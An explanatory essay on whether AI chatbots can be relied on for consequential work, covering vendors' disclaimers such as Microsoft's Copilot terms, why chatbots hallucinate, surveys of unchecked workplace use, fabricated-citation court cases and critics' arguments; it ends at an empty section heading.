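# Whether AI chatbots can be trusted with important work, and what vendors' warnings mean for the decision to use them

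## What the vendors' warnings say and to whom they apply

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks through conversation in ordinary language. The best-known general-purpose ones are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok. People use them to draft letters, summarise documents, look up points of law or medicine, write software and analyse figures. Newer versions can also search the web, read a user's files and act for the user, for instance by sending an email or scheduling a meeting.

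The companies that supply chatbots (vendors) sell them for professional work but also warn that the output may be wrong. Some tell users not to rely on it. This creates a practical problem for deployers, the organisations that use chatbots in their own work or offer them to customers. Can a hospital or law firm reasonably recommend a tool for work where mistakes have serious consequences if its maker advises against relying on it? Much of the disagreement is about the evidence on error rates and human checking. People also interpret the warnings very differently, partly because the wording varies between vendors and between documents from the same vendor.

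### The Copilot dispute of April 2026

A public argument over one such warning began in April 2026, after Reddit users noticed it in the terms for Microsoft's consumer chatbot. In the *Microsoft Copilot Terms of Use*, Microsoft (2025) describes Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and warns in the same passage that it can make mistakes and may not work as intended. Microsoft also tells users not to rely on Copilot for important advice and says they use it at their own risk. People on social media compared the wording to the small print of psychics and ghost hunters.

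In ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*, Nicole Kobie traced part of the wording to 2023 versions of the terms, in which Microsoft described its online services as "for entertainment purposes" and liable to generate incorrect information. The product was then Bing Chat, a conversational companion to Microsoft's search engine. A Microsoft spokesperson told PCMag that the phrase was "legacy language" from Bing Chat's launch, that it no longer matched how people use Copilot, and that the company would change it in the next update.

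That explanation is only partly convincing. The 2023 sentence about entertainment lacked the word "only", and the stricter version apparently dates from October 2025, when Microsoft rewrote the terms. In the same rewrite, Microsoft added rules for shopping through the chatbot and for Copilot Actions, a feature that carries out tasks for the user. The stricter wording may well have been an oversight, but Microsoft made it recently, when people could already use Copilot to run errands and buy goods.

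Microsoft's reply was also narrow. The company disowned the phrase about entertainment but did not withdraw the instruction about important advice, which matters more to anyone considering a serious use. Windows Latest reported that Microsoft regards Copilot as meant for all use cases, but that is a paraphrase. The statement the site quotes, which is the same one PCMag received, does not go that far.

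The spokesperson gave no date for replacing the clause. Windows Latest found the sentence still on Microsoft's website on 10 April 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether Microsoft has removed it since. The Microsoft Services Agreement, a new edition of which took effect on 30 September 2026, is a separate and more general contract for the company's consumer products, so its revision is not the promised one. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes to the Microsoft Services Agreement* (2026) lists only one item about Copilot, which renames the Copilot section and clarifies which versions of Copilot the agreement covers.

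The clause applied to only some of the products with Copilot in their name. Microsoft's Copilot terms cover the standalone apps, the Copilot websites and conversations with Copilot inside other apps. Unless a particular app states otherwise, they exclude Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft sells mainly to organisations for use with their own documents and email. The free Copilot app that an employee opens on a phone therefore carried the entertainment label, while the Microsoft 365 Copilot that a company buys for its staff did not.

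### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

All the vendors have the same technical reason to warn. A chatbot runs on a large language model, which Microsoft's *Transparency Note for Microsoft Copilot (for individuals)* (2026) defines as a model trained on large amounts of text to predict words in sequences. The model uses the conversation so far to calculate how probable each possible next fragment of text is. The software adds one of the probable fragments and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to give high probability to what people wrote, then train it further to favour answers that human raters or automatic tests mark as good.

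Careful writers mostly write true things, so a probable continuation is often true, which is why chatbots are useful. But the calculation measures how well the words fit, and no step in the basic procedure checks whether the finished sentence is true. If a user asks for a court decision that supports an unusual argument, the answer would normally contain two party names, a court and a year. The model can supply all of these in the correct form even when no such decision exists, and the reader can't tell from the style that the case is invented. Output that is fluent and plausible but false or unsupported is usually called hallucination.

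Vendors reduce the problem by connecting the model to a search engine and having it base its answer on the pages it finds, a technique known as grounding. Copilot does this for many factual questions and links to the pages. Microsoft concedes in the same note that answers may misrepresent even highly authoritative pages. These errors can be harder to notice than an invented source because the link works and the page is real. Readers can find them only by opening the page and comparing it with the answer.

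Understanding the warnings requires distinguishing sole reliance from consequential work. Sole reliance means acting on a chatbot's output with no other source, check or qualified person involved. Work is consequential if an undetected error can cause serious loss to someone's health, money, liberty, legal rights or reputation. One often occurs without the other. A cook who follows a chatbot's soup recipe relies on it solely, but little depends on the result. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for arguments and then reads every case herself is doing consequential work without sole reliance. Her reading is a form of human review, in which a person examines the output before anyone uses it and has the power to correct or reject it. A warning against sole reliance does not rule out her use of the chatbot, but a warning against consequential use would.

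### Where the warnings appear

Vendors put their warnings in several kinds of document, each with a different purpose. Microsoft's documents include examples of every kind.

Consumer terms are the contract that an individual accepts by using a product. Copilot users accept both the Microsoft Services Agreement and the Copilot terms, which add to it and prevail where the two conflict. Microsoft (2025) states in the *Microsoft Services Agreement*, effective 30 September 2025, that its AI services are not substitutes for professional advice. The 2024 edition included a similar statement, according to Windows Central's *Even Microsoft doesn't think AI is 'designed or intended' to substitute professionals* (2024).

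Business terms are part of the contract between a vendor and an organisation. In its general terms for business online services, Microsoft warns in capital letters that the services are not designed for "High-Risk Use", meaning any use in which an error or failure of the service could result in death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. It does not ban such use outright, but the customer must build its application so that a failure does not reduce safety below a reasonable and lawful level, and the customer carries the risk. Microsoft also rules out treating the services as a substitute for professional medical advice, diagnosis or judgment.

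The definition of High-Risk Use depends on physical harm, so it does not cover a false citation in a court filing or a wrong figure in a loan application, though either could ruin somebody. A company that read only this warning might conclude that its legal and financial work was of no special concern to the vendor, but the usage policy shows otherwise.

Usage policies cover what people may do with a product, not how far they should believe it. Microsoft's documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot directs organisations to an Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct and individuals to a section of the Services Agreement. The business terms require customers to follow the enterprise code, and Microsoft may restrict access for those who break it.

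Product documentation explains how a system works and where it fails, and it tends to be the most candid of the layers. In the transparency note for people who sign in with a personal account, Microsoft encourages users to review all content before they make decisions or act on it. It asks for more care with agents, versions that carry out tasks by themselves, when their actions could have significant or irreversible consequences. Microsoft also defines performance broadly as the application working as users expect, rather than as accuracy, on the ground that two users may disagree about how useful the same answer is. That definition may be fair for a poem, but it gives someone deploying the system to answer questions about drug doses no measure of how often the answers will be wrong.

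In the same note, Microsoft describes the personal version of Copilot as a way to get from an idea to finished work, including documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The note dates from November 2026, seven months after the dispute. Microsoft therefore presents the product as a tool for work, whether or not the entertainment clause still applies.

Documentation mostly informs customers rather than binding them, although this varies. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists a June 2026 amendment to the business terms for Azure, the company's cloud platform. The amendment was meant to apply certain conditions, including that customers comply with technical documentation, to every Azure service that incorporates AI.

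The last type of warning is a short line on the screen, typically next to the box where the user types. Microsoft, for example, uses the interface to remind people that Copilot can make mistakes. Users can't avoid this warning as easily as the others, but it is too short to include conditions or exceptions, or to distinguish low-stakes questions, such as those about a recipe, from high-stakes ones, such as those about a prescription.

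### Which terms bind whom

If an accountant asks Copilot a tax question at work while signed in with a personal account, she is the one who has accepted the consumer terms, including the instruction about important advice. Her employer has no contract with Microsoft covering that conversation. The terms may not even allow this use, because they restrict Copilot to the user's "own personal use". That phrase directly follows a ban on bots and scrapers, so Microsoft may have been thinking more of automated access than of office work, but a cautious employer would not rely on that reading.

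Under the Services Agreement, if a user signs in with a work account, her organisation's contract with Microsoft may apply in place of the consumer terms. The employer is the customer under that contract and must follow the business terms and the enterprise code. Because its staff type the questions, the employer has to pass the relevant limits on to them through its own rules or training.

Small firms can come under terms that Microsoft wrote for private individuals. Under the Services Agreement, anyone who opens a consumer account on behalf of a business declares that they have authority to bind the business, which then becomes subject to the agreement. Large customers may also encounter these terms, because Microsoft applies the Services Agreement to employees' use of Bing where a business service offers Bing search as an option.

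Which terms apply also depends on the date of the contract. Consumers accept new terms by continuing to use Copilot after those terms take effect. For a business subscription, the terms in force at purchase or renewal stay fixed until it ends, although Microsoft may add terms for new features. Microsoft amended its business wording on the responsible use of AI several times during 2026, most recently on 15 November, when it clarified provisions about output. Two companies with the same product may therefore have different wording in their contracts, and an employer needs the edition that matches its own subscription to know its obligations. A court might not enforce all of that wording.

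### Four different instructions

Other vendors' warnings don't use the word "entertainment". ITPro reported in April 2026 that xAI asks users not to treat output as their "sole source of truth" or of facts, or as professional advice. OpenAI uses the same language, according to ITPro, and adds that its service may contain errors. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs "may not always be accurate" and that its actions may contain errors. These warnings and Microsoft's documents contain four distinct messages, which commentary on the Copilot dispute tended to treat as one.

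A notice that output may be wrong, like the sentence from Anthropic, does not by itself prohibit any use. A surgeon and a student planning a holiday get the same information, and each has to decide what to do about it. Vendors often add advice. Microsoft, for example, tells Copilot users to check the output before they make decisions or act.

xAI and OpenAI use the same wording to warn users against relying solely on a chatbot. Users can still use one for consequential work if something else also supports the conclusion. The sentence ITPro quotes does not specify what would count as a second source. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure presumably does not count, and a different chatbot's answer is doubtful as a second source, because vendors train their models on much of the same text and the models can share a mistake. The second half of the sentence, on professional advice, is stricter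 because the word "sole" does not apply to it. A solicitor who uses ChatGPT to find arguments and then reads the authorities complies with both halves, but a tenant who takes the chatbot's reading of her lease as legal advice goes against the second, even if she has also looked at a website.

Microsoft's instruction not to rely on Copilot for important advice has no such qualifier. Read literally, it rules out relying on Copilot for any important advice, checked or unchecked. But in the same document Microsoft advises users to check answers before deciding or acting, which would be pointless if no decision could ever follow. The more coherent reading is that a user who has verified an answer is relying on the verification, and that Microsoft objects to relying on unverified answers. The warning is still stricter than the one from xAI and OpenAI, and vaguer, because Microsoft does not explain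 which advice is important. The entertainment clause would be stricter than all of these if Microsoft meant it literally, since it would exclude every working use however thorough the check, but the company says it no longer means that.

In 2025, Microsoft added a rule on decisions about people to its Services Agreement. The rule bars users from letting its AI services make decisions or take actions "without appropriate human oversight" where these may seriously affect a person's legal or financial position, job prospects, life opportunities or human rights, or may cause physical or psychological harm. ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Copilot Terms of Service*, a page that tracks changes in the company's terms, quotes the same clause from the edition of 30 September 2026. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* contains a nearly identical prohibition for business customers. The rule protects the people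 affected by these decisions, who usually have no contract with Microsoft and have never seen a warning. It applies even when the AI's decision is accurate, so an employer who let a chatbot reject a job applicant without human supervision would break it even if the applicant was plainly unqualified.

The same task can comply with one instruction and violate another. The table applies each instruction to three cases: a firm that checks a chatbot's answer about its own tax bill against official guidance, a firm that files its tax return based only on the chatbot's answer, and a firm that has a chatbot reject job applicants without supervision.

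| Instruction | Tax answer, checked | Tax answer, unchecked | Applicants rejected, nobody supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output may be wrong | Open | Open, at the firm's own risk | Open, as far as this notice goes |
| Do not use it as the sole source | Open | Ruled out | Ruled out if nothing else informs the choice |
| Do not rely on it for important advice | Open, if checking counts | Ruled out | Probably ruled out |
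| No consequential decisions about a person without human oversight | Outside the rule | Outside the rule | Ruled out |

Only the last rule makes human involvement a condition of use, and it depends more than the others on a single word, "appropriate", which Microsoft does not define in the clause. A manager who reads every application and uses the chatbot's ranking as a second opinion would satisfy almost any definition. The clause does not make clear whether it is enough for a manager to approve two hundred of the chatbot's rejections in an afternoon, with one click each.

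## How people use chatbots at work, and whether the warnings affect them

Most of the evidence on whether people check a chatbot's output comes from asking them. One of the largest surveys is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. The researchers surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, and aimed for a representative sample in each country. KPMG paid for part of the work, although the university team says it carried out the research independently.

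### What workers say about checking

In the survey, 58% of employees said they deliberately used AI at work at least every few months. The questions covered AI in general, but 73% of users said they used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude. Among users, 66% had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

These two percentages are easy to overstate because they include people who answered "rarely". 42% relied on unevaluated output at least sometimes, and 31% made mistakes that often. But the researchers suspect that people under-report behaviour that makes them look careless, even in an anonymous survey. People also can't report mistakes they never noticed, so the true share who made one is probably higher than 56%.

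The same employees often used tools their employer had not supplied. Of those who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools, 42% used tools from their employer and 18% paid for a public tool themselves (they could choose more than one). They therefore probably did much of this work under consumer terms, which are the strictest about important advice and which the employer never signed. Supplying an approved tool doesn't necessarily stop this. Gartner (2026) surveyed 574 people in Australia and found that 38% of employees were expected to use AI in their jobs. Employers gave 85% of that group an official tool, but 86% also used personal ones.

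The Melbourne figures are almost two years old, though journalists still cite them as current, as Exame's *Confiar na IA sem checar pode virar erro de gestão* (2026) did in October. The newer surveys that asked about checking are smaller and come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Cawley (2026), in *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'*, reported on a survey of 2,000 UK workers for O'Reilly, a publisher that sells technical training. Only 24% said they verify AI's answers, and 39% had acted on an answer that proved inaccurate or unsuitable. Use.AI, an AI vendor, surveyed 8,316 adults who use AI in their jobs, and 34% admitted using AI-generated material without checking it, according to Monitorul de Galati's *Inteligenţa artificială le complică munca angajaţilor*.

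If 24% verify, about 76% would seem not to, which is more than double the Use.AI figure. The gap is probably due to differences in the questions. Someone who checks contracts but not emails could reasonably say she doesn't verify as a rule, yet hesitate to say she uses material unchecked. Unchecked use is common in all the surveys, but none of them gives a reliable percentage for it.

The surveys also provide little information about what people left unchecked. Brightmore (2026), in *Who is responsible for AI mistakes?*, cites an Australian survey by 9News in which most users turned to AI for minor tasks such as writing emails. A third used it for reports, presentations, translations, research or answers to customers' questions. Not checking an email about a meeting room is sensible. A deployer would worry about the share of consequential work that goes out unchecked, which these surveys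 don't measure.

In a survey of Australian executives by Workiva, which sells reporting software, 21% said that internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company (Mitchell, 2026, *Australian executives trust AI despite audit error findings*). Yet 79% were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output that no person had reviewed. Workers seem more doubtful. In a survey by the software company Appian, 60% of Australian workers had noticed an AI error at work and only 14% fully trusted AI output in their organisation (Sugue, 2026, *Australian workers mistrust AI as errors hit workplaces*). The contrast is weaker than it looks, though, because an executive can be "somewhat confident" in the output without fully trusting it.

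### What people have been observed to do

Software that monitors office computers measures use more directly. ActivTrak, which sells such software, analysed the activity of 163,638 employees at 1,111 organisations, including law firms, insurers and health care providers. Global News reported that the analysis found 80% of employees now use AI tools, up from 53% in 2023. ActivTrak could only include organisations whose computer activity it could collect, so they may not be typical.

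Self-reports show that AI use at work has grown quickly, but they disagree about how common it is. In LSE and Protiviti's *AI at work* (2026), a survey of 3,001 professional employees, 74% said they used AI at work, up from 29% in 2024. But the Melbourne researchers found that 67% of employees in 17 countries were already using it at the end of 2024, counting rare and occasional use. The two figures for 2024 differ by a factor of more than two, presumably because the surveys asked different people and defined use differently, so levels from different surveys can't safely be compared.

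Another, more basic limit of activity logs is that they don't show whether users check a chatbot's answers. A log can record that an accountant had ChatGPT open from 9:10 to 9:30, but not whether she then compared the answer with the official guidance. The observed evidence on checking comes mainly from cases in which the check failed and an outsider noticed.

### Four failures

In 2023, two lawyers in New York needed precedents to keep a client's injury claim against the airline Avianca from being dismissed. They used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such incidents. Their submission cited at least six decisions that did not exist. The lawyers had treated ChatGPT's output as their sole source of truth, which OpenAI now tells users not to do. They could have looked up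 each decision in a court database or law library. When opposing counsel and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, more for defending the false citations than for the original error.

Consultants have made similar mistakes. Kurir's *Koristimo AI mnogo više nego što mu verujemo* recounts how Deloitte gave an Australian government body a report that cited nonexistent academic studies and attributed an invented quotation to a federal judge. Given a vendor's warning that output may be wrong, the obvious check would have been to open every reference and look for the quotation in the judgment. The errors came to light after Deloitte had delivered the report, and it refunded part of its fee.

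The third case concerns a child prosecuted over something he allegedly did at age 11. His solicitors asked the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, to reconsider the charge. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue, and her written record referred three times to a Court of Appeal decision that doesn't exist. A search for the case number would have exposed the error. Six days later a second official, the Chief Crown Prosecutor, confirmed the decision with the false citation still in the record. The boy's lawyers found the error after the service sent them the record in October. The High Court held that the error had not changed the outcome. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) describes these events, drawing on the court's judgment.

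The Guardian understands that the false citation came from an AI answer shown during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may never have opened a chatbot or accepted its terms, so she may not have seen the warnings in them. Search engines now put AI-generated answers above or among ordinary results, and a person in a hurry can read one without thinking of it as AI output.

In the fourth case, a police officer gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and had it write her victim personal statement (VPS), the document in which a victim tells the court how a crime has affected her. The officer asked for a statement that would meet the higher category of harm in the sentencing guideline, with the aim "to achieve the highest sentence and the most tear-jerking VPS" (quoted in Dolan and Hill, 2026, *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*). The offender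 raised the matter when he sought permission to appeal against his sentence. The court refused his application but said no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way.

Microsoft's warnings that Copilot makes mistakes would not have helped much here. The statement drew on the victim's interview, so someone checking it for invented facts might have approved it. It was wrong because a court relies on such a statement as the victim's own account, and the officer had asked for one written to produce an effect. The useful check was to have the victim give the account in her own words.

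In each of these cases, the organisation that produced the document released it without catching the problem. In three of them, an opponent found it. Opponents in litigation have a strong motive to look for errors, but most office work has no such reader, and a false figure in an internal market analysis could go unnoticed for years. However, we can't tell from these cases how often ordinary checking works, because an invented reference that a colleague removes before release never becomes a case.

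### How many court cases there are

Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started his database in April 2025. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The total was 1,455 in May.

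The people responsible are more often members of the public than lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October, 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. People without a lawyer may not know that chatbots can invent cases, or where to look a case up. Lawyers have less excuse, but the entries involving them rose steeply, from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The courts usually did not establish which tool a lawyer had used. ChatGPT is the tool named most often, but at least 30 entries name products made specifically for lawyers.

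Looking up the citation would have exposed only some of these errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* summarises an analysis by LawDistrict of 3,609 errors in American cases. Of these, 53% were invented decisions, which a search exposes in a minute. Another 26% were misdescriptions of real decisions, and 20% were false quotations. To find those, someone has to read the decision, which takes much longer, and spotting a misdescription also takes legal knowledge.

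The barrister Lee (2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed British cases of AI hallucinations or fake citations by late October in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

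The number of new cases may now be falling. Charlotin told Robert that he had logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Some of the decline may be an artefact, because he adds decisions as he and others find them, so the latest quarters are probably the least complete. If the decline is real, cases have fallen even faster relative to lawyers' use of AI, which has been rising. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer used AI on the job, compared with 80% a year earlier.

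Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, given how many documents courts receive, but nobody knows how many filings involved AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. The database therefore can't provide an error rate, though it does prove that these failures recur and show who gets caught.

### Whether a warning changes what people do

To measure the effect of a warning, researchers would randomly assign people to use a chatbot with or without it, plant errors in some of the answers, and count how many errors each group accepted. They would also have to count the correct answers each group rejected, because a warning that makes people distrust every answer is of little use. Surveys and court records can't isolate the effect, but they show what happened when warnings were plentiful, which is weaker evidence that still has some value.

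Lawyers received about as strong a warning as any profession could. The Avianca case made news around the world in 2023, and the lawyers involved were fined and publicly humiliated. The programmer Willison (2025) had expected the story to keep lawyers and other professionals from making similar mistakes, but later called that expectation naive. American entries involving lawyers rose about fiftyfold between 2023 and 2025. Many more lawyers were using chatbots by then, so the publicity may have prevented some cases, but it didn't prevent enough. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes an American judge who wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse". Charlotin attributes this year's apparent decline in entries largely to better AI models and tools, rather than to more careful lawyers.

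Vendors' warnings are weaker than that, partly because few people seem to read the terms. The strict version of the Copilot entertainment clause attracted little attention for about six months, even though it was one of the oddest sentences in the contract. Many workers don't know their employer's AI rules either. In the Melbourne survey, 56% of AI users had used a tool at work without knowing whether it was allowed, and two thirds of users in the 9News survey didn't know whether their employer had a policy on AI.

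Employees don't always follow explicit workplace rules on AI. The Melbourne researchers found that 67% of AI users in organisations that had banned generative AI reported using AI against the rules or uploading sensitive material, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. They concluded that bans may be ineffective. The difference is partly a matter of definition, because employees can hardly break a policy that doesn't exist. Employers may also introduce bans because staff are already misusing the tools. Still, two thirds is a very high rate of disobedience given that employers can discipline their staff, and ignoring a vendor's small-print warning carries no such penalty.

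A warning on the screen at least reaches the user while she is working, but it looks the same under a correct answer and a false one, so it doesn't help her choose which answers to check. If the first fifty answers she checks are correct, she has little reason to keep noticing the warning. iStart's *The silent threat of AI complacency* describes a similar change among employees, who went from questioning AI output to accepting it, and in some cases stopped reviewing it. Complacency grew when the work was mentally demanding. It also grew in teams whose members depended on one another, because people assumed that someone else would catch the error.

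An expression of doubt within the answer could avoid this problem, because it can vary from one answer to the next. A chatbot might state one date flatly and add that it is unsure of another. Kurir's columnist, who works with data for banks, argues that people naturally check an answer that sounds uncertain and accept one that sounds confident. That is plausible, but if the chatbot sounds confident when it is wrong, the doubts it expresses elsewhere will draw the user's attention away from the error. The value of these doubts therefore depends on whether they appear where the chatbot is wrong.

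### Medical disclaimers have become rarer

Vendors used to have their models include a warning in answers to health questions, typically saying that the chatbot was not a doctor. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) examined how common these disclaimers were in successive generations of models. The lead researcher tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and xAI, the oldest from 2022, on 500 health questions, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI companies stop issuing medical disclaimers* (2025). The study also covered models that interpret medical images.

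Morton reports in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* that disclaimers became significantly less common between 2022 and 2025, and that the recent models rarely included them. Sharma and her colleagues consider this a potential safety concern because even a highly accurate model is no substitute for professional advice, and without a disclaimer users may overestimate how reliable or authoritative an answer is.

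The study measured what the models wrote but not what patients did after reading it. If people had learned to skip the disclaimer, losing it may have made little difference. But the change undermines one defence of the vendors, that they keep reminding users of the chatbots' limits. A patient who asks a chatbot about a scan is much less likely to see a warning in the vendor's terms of use than one in the answer.

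### Pressure in the other direction

Many workers know the risks and still don't check AI output, partly because checking takes time. In the Use.AI survey, 39% said checking and correcting AI material had taken them longer than producing their own version. ITPro's *The most useful thing a leader can do right now* describes a company whose employees saved 11 hours a week with AI and then spent 6.4 hours supplying it with data, correcting its output and tidying up the results. Employees who skip the corrections keep more of the time saved, unless someone later finds a mistake.

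Employers often encourage employees to save time with AI but leave them to check its output. In a survey of 112,000 people by Culture Amp, which makes software for personnel departments, 85% said their employer encouraged them to explore and experiment with AI, and 86% of AI users said they understood the risks. LSE and Protiviti researchers found that 48% of professional employees worried about being judged for using AI too little, while only 20% worried about being judged for using it at all. AI users put 72% of the time they saved into other work. A manager who fills the saved hours with new tasks is in effect deciding that employees won't use them to check the AI's output.

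More than one in five workers in Appian's survey said their organisation discouraged staff from challenging AI recommendations or decisions. Vendors also send mixed messages. Microsoft, for example, promotes Copilot as a tool for finished work but asks people to review its output. When managers and vendors both tell employees that a tool will save them hours, employees will probably give their managers' view more weight than the grey on-screen warning that the tool can make mistakes.

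Training may do more than a warning, because it can teach people what to check and how. Lockey and Gillespie report in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* that employees with AI training and literacy evaluate output more critically and make fewer errors. This is a correlation, and careful people may be more likely to sign up for courses. Trained employees were also much more likely to use AI in the LSE and Protiviti survey, at 93% compared with 50% of untrained employees. An employer that trains its staff should therefore expect more AI-assisted work along with more careful work, and the total number of errors could rise or fall.

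## The case against recommending chatbots for consequential work

If many workers use chatbots' answers unchecked and warnings do little to stop them, an employer who recommends a chatbot should expect some staff to rely on it alone. The case against chatbots is therefore strongest as an objection to the recommendation rather than to careless users. It holds that nobody should advise people to use a general-purpose chatbot for consequential work, even if chatbots are useful and usually right, because users can't tell which answers are wrong and can't easily check them all.

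### How far the critics go

The linguist Emily Bender goes further than most. In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting* (2023), she told an audience at a Toronto children's hospital that there were "almost no appropriate use cases" for the technology. *Why you should refuse to let your doctor record you* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) urges patients to refuse software that records an appointment and drafts the medical note, and urges clinics not to adopt it. Such software isn't a chatbot, but it raises the same problem of a professional approving text that a model wrote.

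Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects that language models never check facts. Their output is "often right, but also routinely wrong", he wrote in a 2025 post quoted in Mind Matters' *Insights into why chatbots hallucinate, spewing false information*. He accepts uses in which an occasional error does little harm. In AFP's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), he calls the models "very useful" for coding and brainstorming. A programmer can at least run the code to see whether it works, though faulty software can do great harm. Still, in October 2026 he asked in *Marcus on AI* whether generative AI would do more harm than good, and added that things weren't looking great.

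ECRI, an American non-profit that works on patient safety, put the misuse of chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. But ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* also says chatbots can provide valuable assistance. It advises users to verify answers with a knowledgeable source, and hospitals to train clinicians and audit the tools. ECRI tested only general chatbots and left out products designed for health care, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*. ECRI therefore opposes relying on unverified answers rather than all use of chatbots. Similarly, courts, bar associations and law societies have been telling lawyers to be cautious for two years, according to Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025).

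### Errors without a signal

The critics' most basic argument is that a chatbot's false answers look like its true ones, so a person who asks because she doesn't know the answer can't tell them apart by reading. In consequential work, acting on a false answer may cause serious harm. They conclude that she can't safely act on any answer without outside evidence, and that nobody should recommend the chatbot to her as a source of answers.

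ECRI asked a chatbot whether surgical staff could place a return electrode over a patient's shoulder blade, and the chatbot wrongly said they could. In electrosurgery, a current cuts or seals tissue and leaves the body through this electrode, and poor placement can burn the patient. A nurse who had to ask would have had no reason to doubt the reply.

Developers partly encourage confident errors by the way they score models. Cole, in *Why do AI models hallucinate?*, describes a 2026 paper in *Nature* by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, who examined ten of the main tests that companies use to rank their models. Nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know", so a model that guesses will score higher than one that admits ignorance. According to *In Large Language Models We Trust*, researchers have also been unable to define "safe operating ranges" for language models, so users cannot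 stay within known limits as a crane operator stays below a maximum load.

Bender (2024), in *Information literacy and chatbots as search*, adds that a system that is right 95% of the time is "arguably more dangerous" than one that is right half the time, because people trust it more and check it less. This may be true, but only if people check it much less. Given the same questions, the better system makes a tenth as many errors. If users of the worse system miss 5% of its errors, users of the better one would have to miss more than half of its errors before more got through. Bender gives no data on either rate. Her argument is also weaker if users can learn which kinds of question the system tends to get wrong.

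### The cost of a safe check

Joshua Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that a chatbot's net value to a lawyer will often be negligible. The net value is the time the chatbot saves minus the time the lawyer needs to verify its output. Because she must not mislead the court, she has to verify everything, and more thoroughly as the stakes rise. She could save more time by checking quickly, but then she would miss errors.

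A personal blog post, *Patterns of pathological behaviour which I have observed with LLMs*, generalizes this into a dilemma in which people who can check an answer independently don't need the model, and people who can't check it can never be confident in it. That is too strong, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A lawyer might need an afternoon to find a suitable precedent but only twenty minutes to read the one a chatbot suggests.

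The dilemma is more serious for omissions. As Bender and Muldowney point out, a doctor can compare what is in a draft note with what just happened, but it is much harder to remember what should be there and isn't. A lawyer who wants to know whether the chatbot overlooked a better precedent has to do the search she hoped to avoid.

In Slaw, a Canadian legal magazine, a critic of Yuvaraj's paper replies that lawyers already verify everything, including memos from junior colleagues, and that even a draft of 60% quality saves meaningful time. One reader objected that an invented case creates extra work, because a lawyer can spend a long time looking for it. That is plausible for an obscure decision, though a database search will usually show quickly whether a case exists.

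Yuvaraj calls his claim a hypothesis, and neither he nor his critic timed lawyers at work. A large minority of workers in the Use.AI survey lost time to checking and correcting, which suggests that the time saving disappears for some tasks but not all.

### Responsibility without reasoning

Someone who signs a legal opinion, a diagnosis or a dismissal letter has to give reasons for it and defend them when somebody objects. A person who adopts a chatbot's conclusion has no reasons of her own to give. She can't inspect the chatbot's reasoning either, because, as *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (Yuvaraj, 2025) points out, she knows only the question and the answer for sure. An employer who recommends working this way makes her responsible for reasoning she neither did nor examined.

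Signing a chatbot's work differs from signing an employee's, as managers do every day, because an employee can explain the work and be held responsible for it. A partner in a law firm can ask a junior where he looked and why he rejected another reading, and the junior could lose his job if he was careless. When people tell Bender that humans make mistakes too, she replies that humans are accountable for what they say. A chatbot will give reasons when asked, but these are more generated text and may not describe how it produced the answer.

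The argument is weaker when a professional can redo the reasoning. A lawyer who reads the suggested case and finds that it supports her point has her own reason for citing it, but a manager who receives a ranking of 300 applicants can't easily reconstruct why one of them came fortieth. Bender and Muldowney also think the work itself has value, since a doctor reflects on the patient's symptoms and needs when writing up a visit, and may not do so when only approving a draft.

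### Many users with the same error

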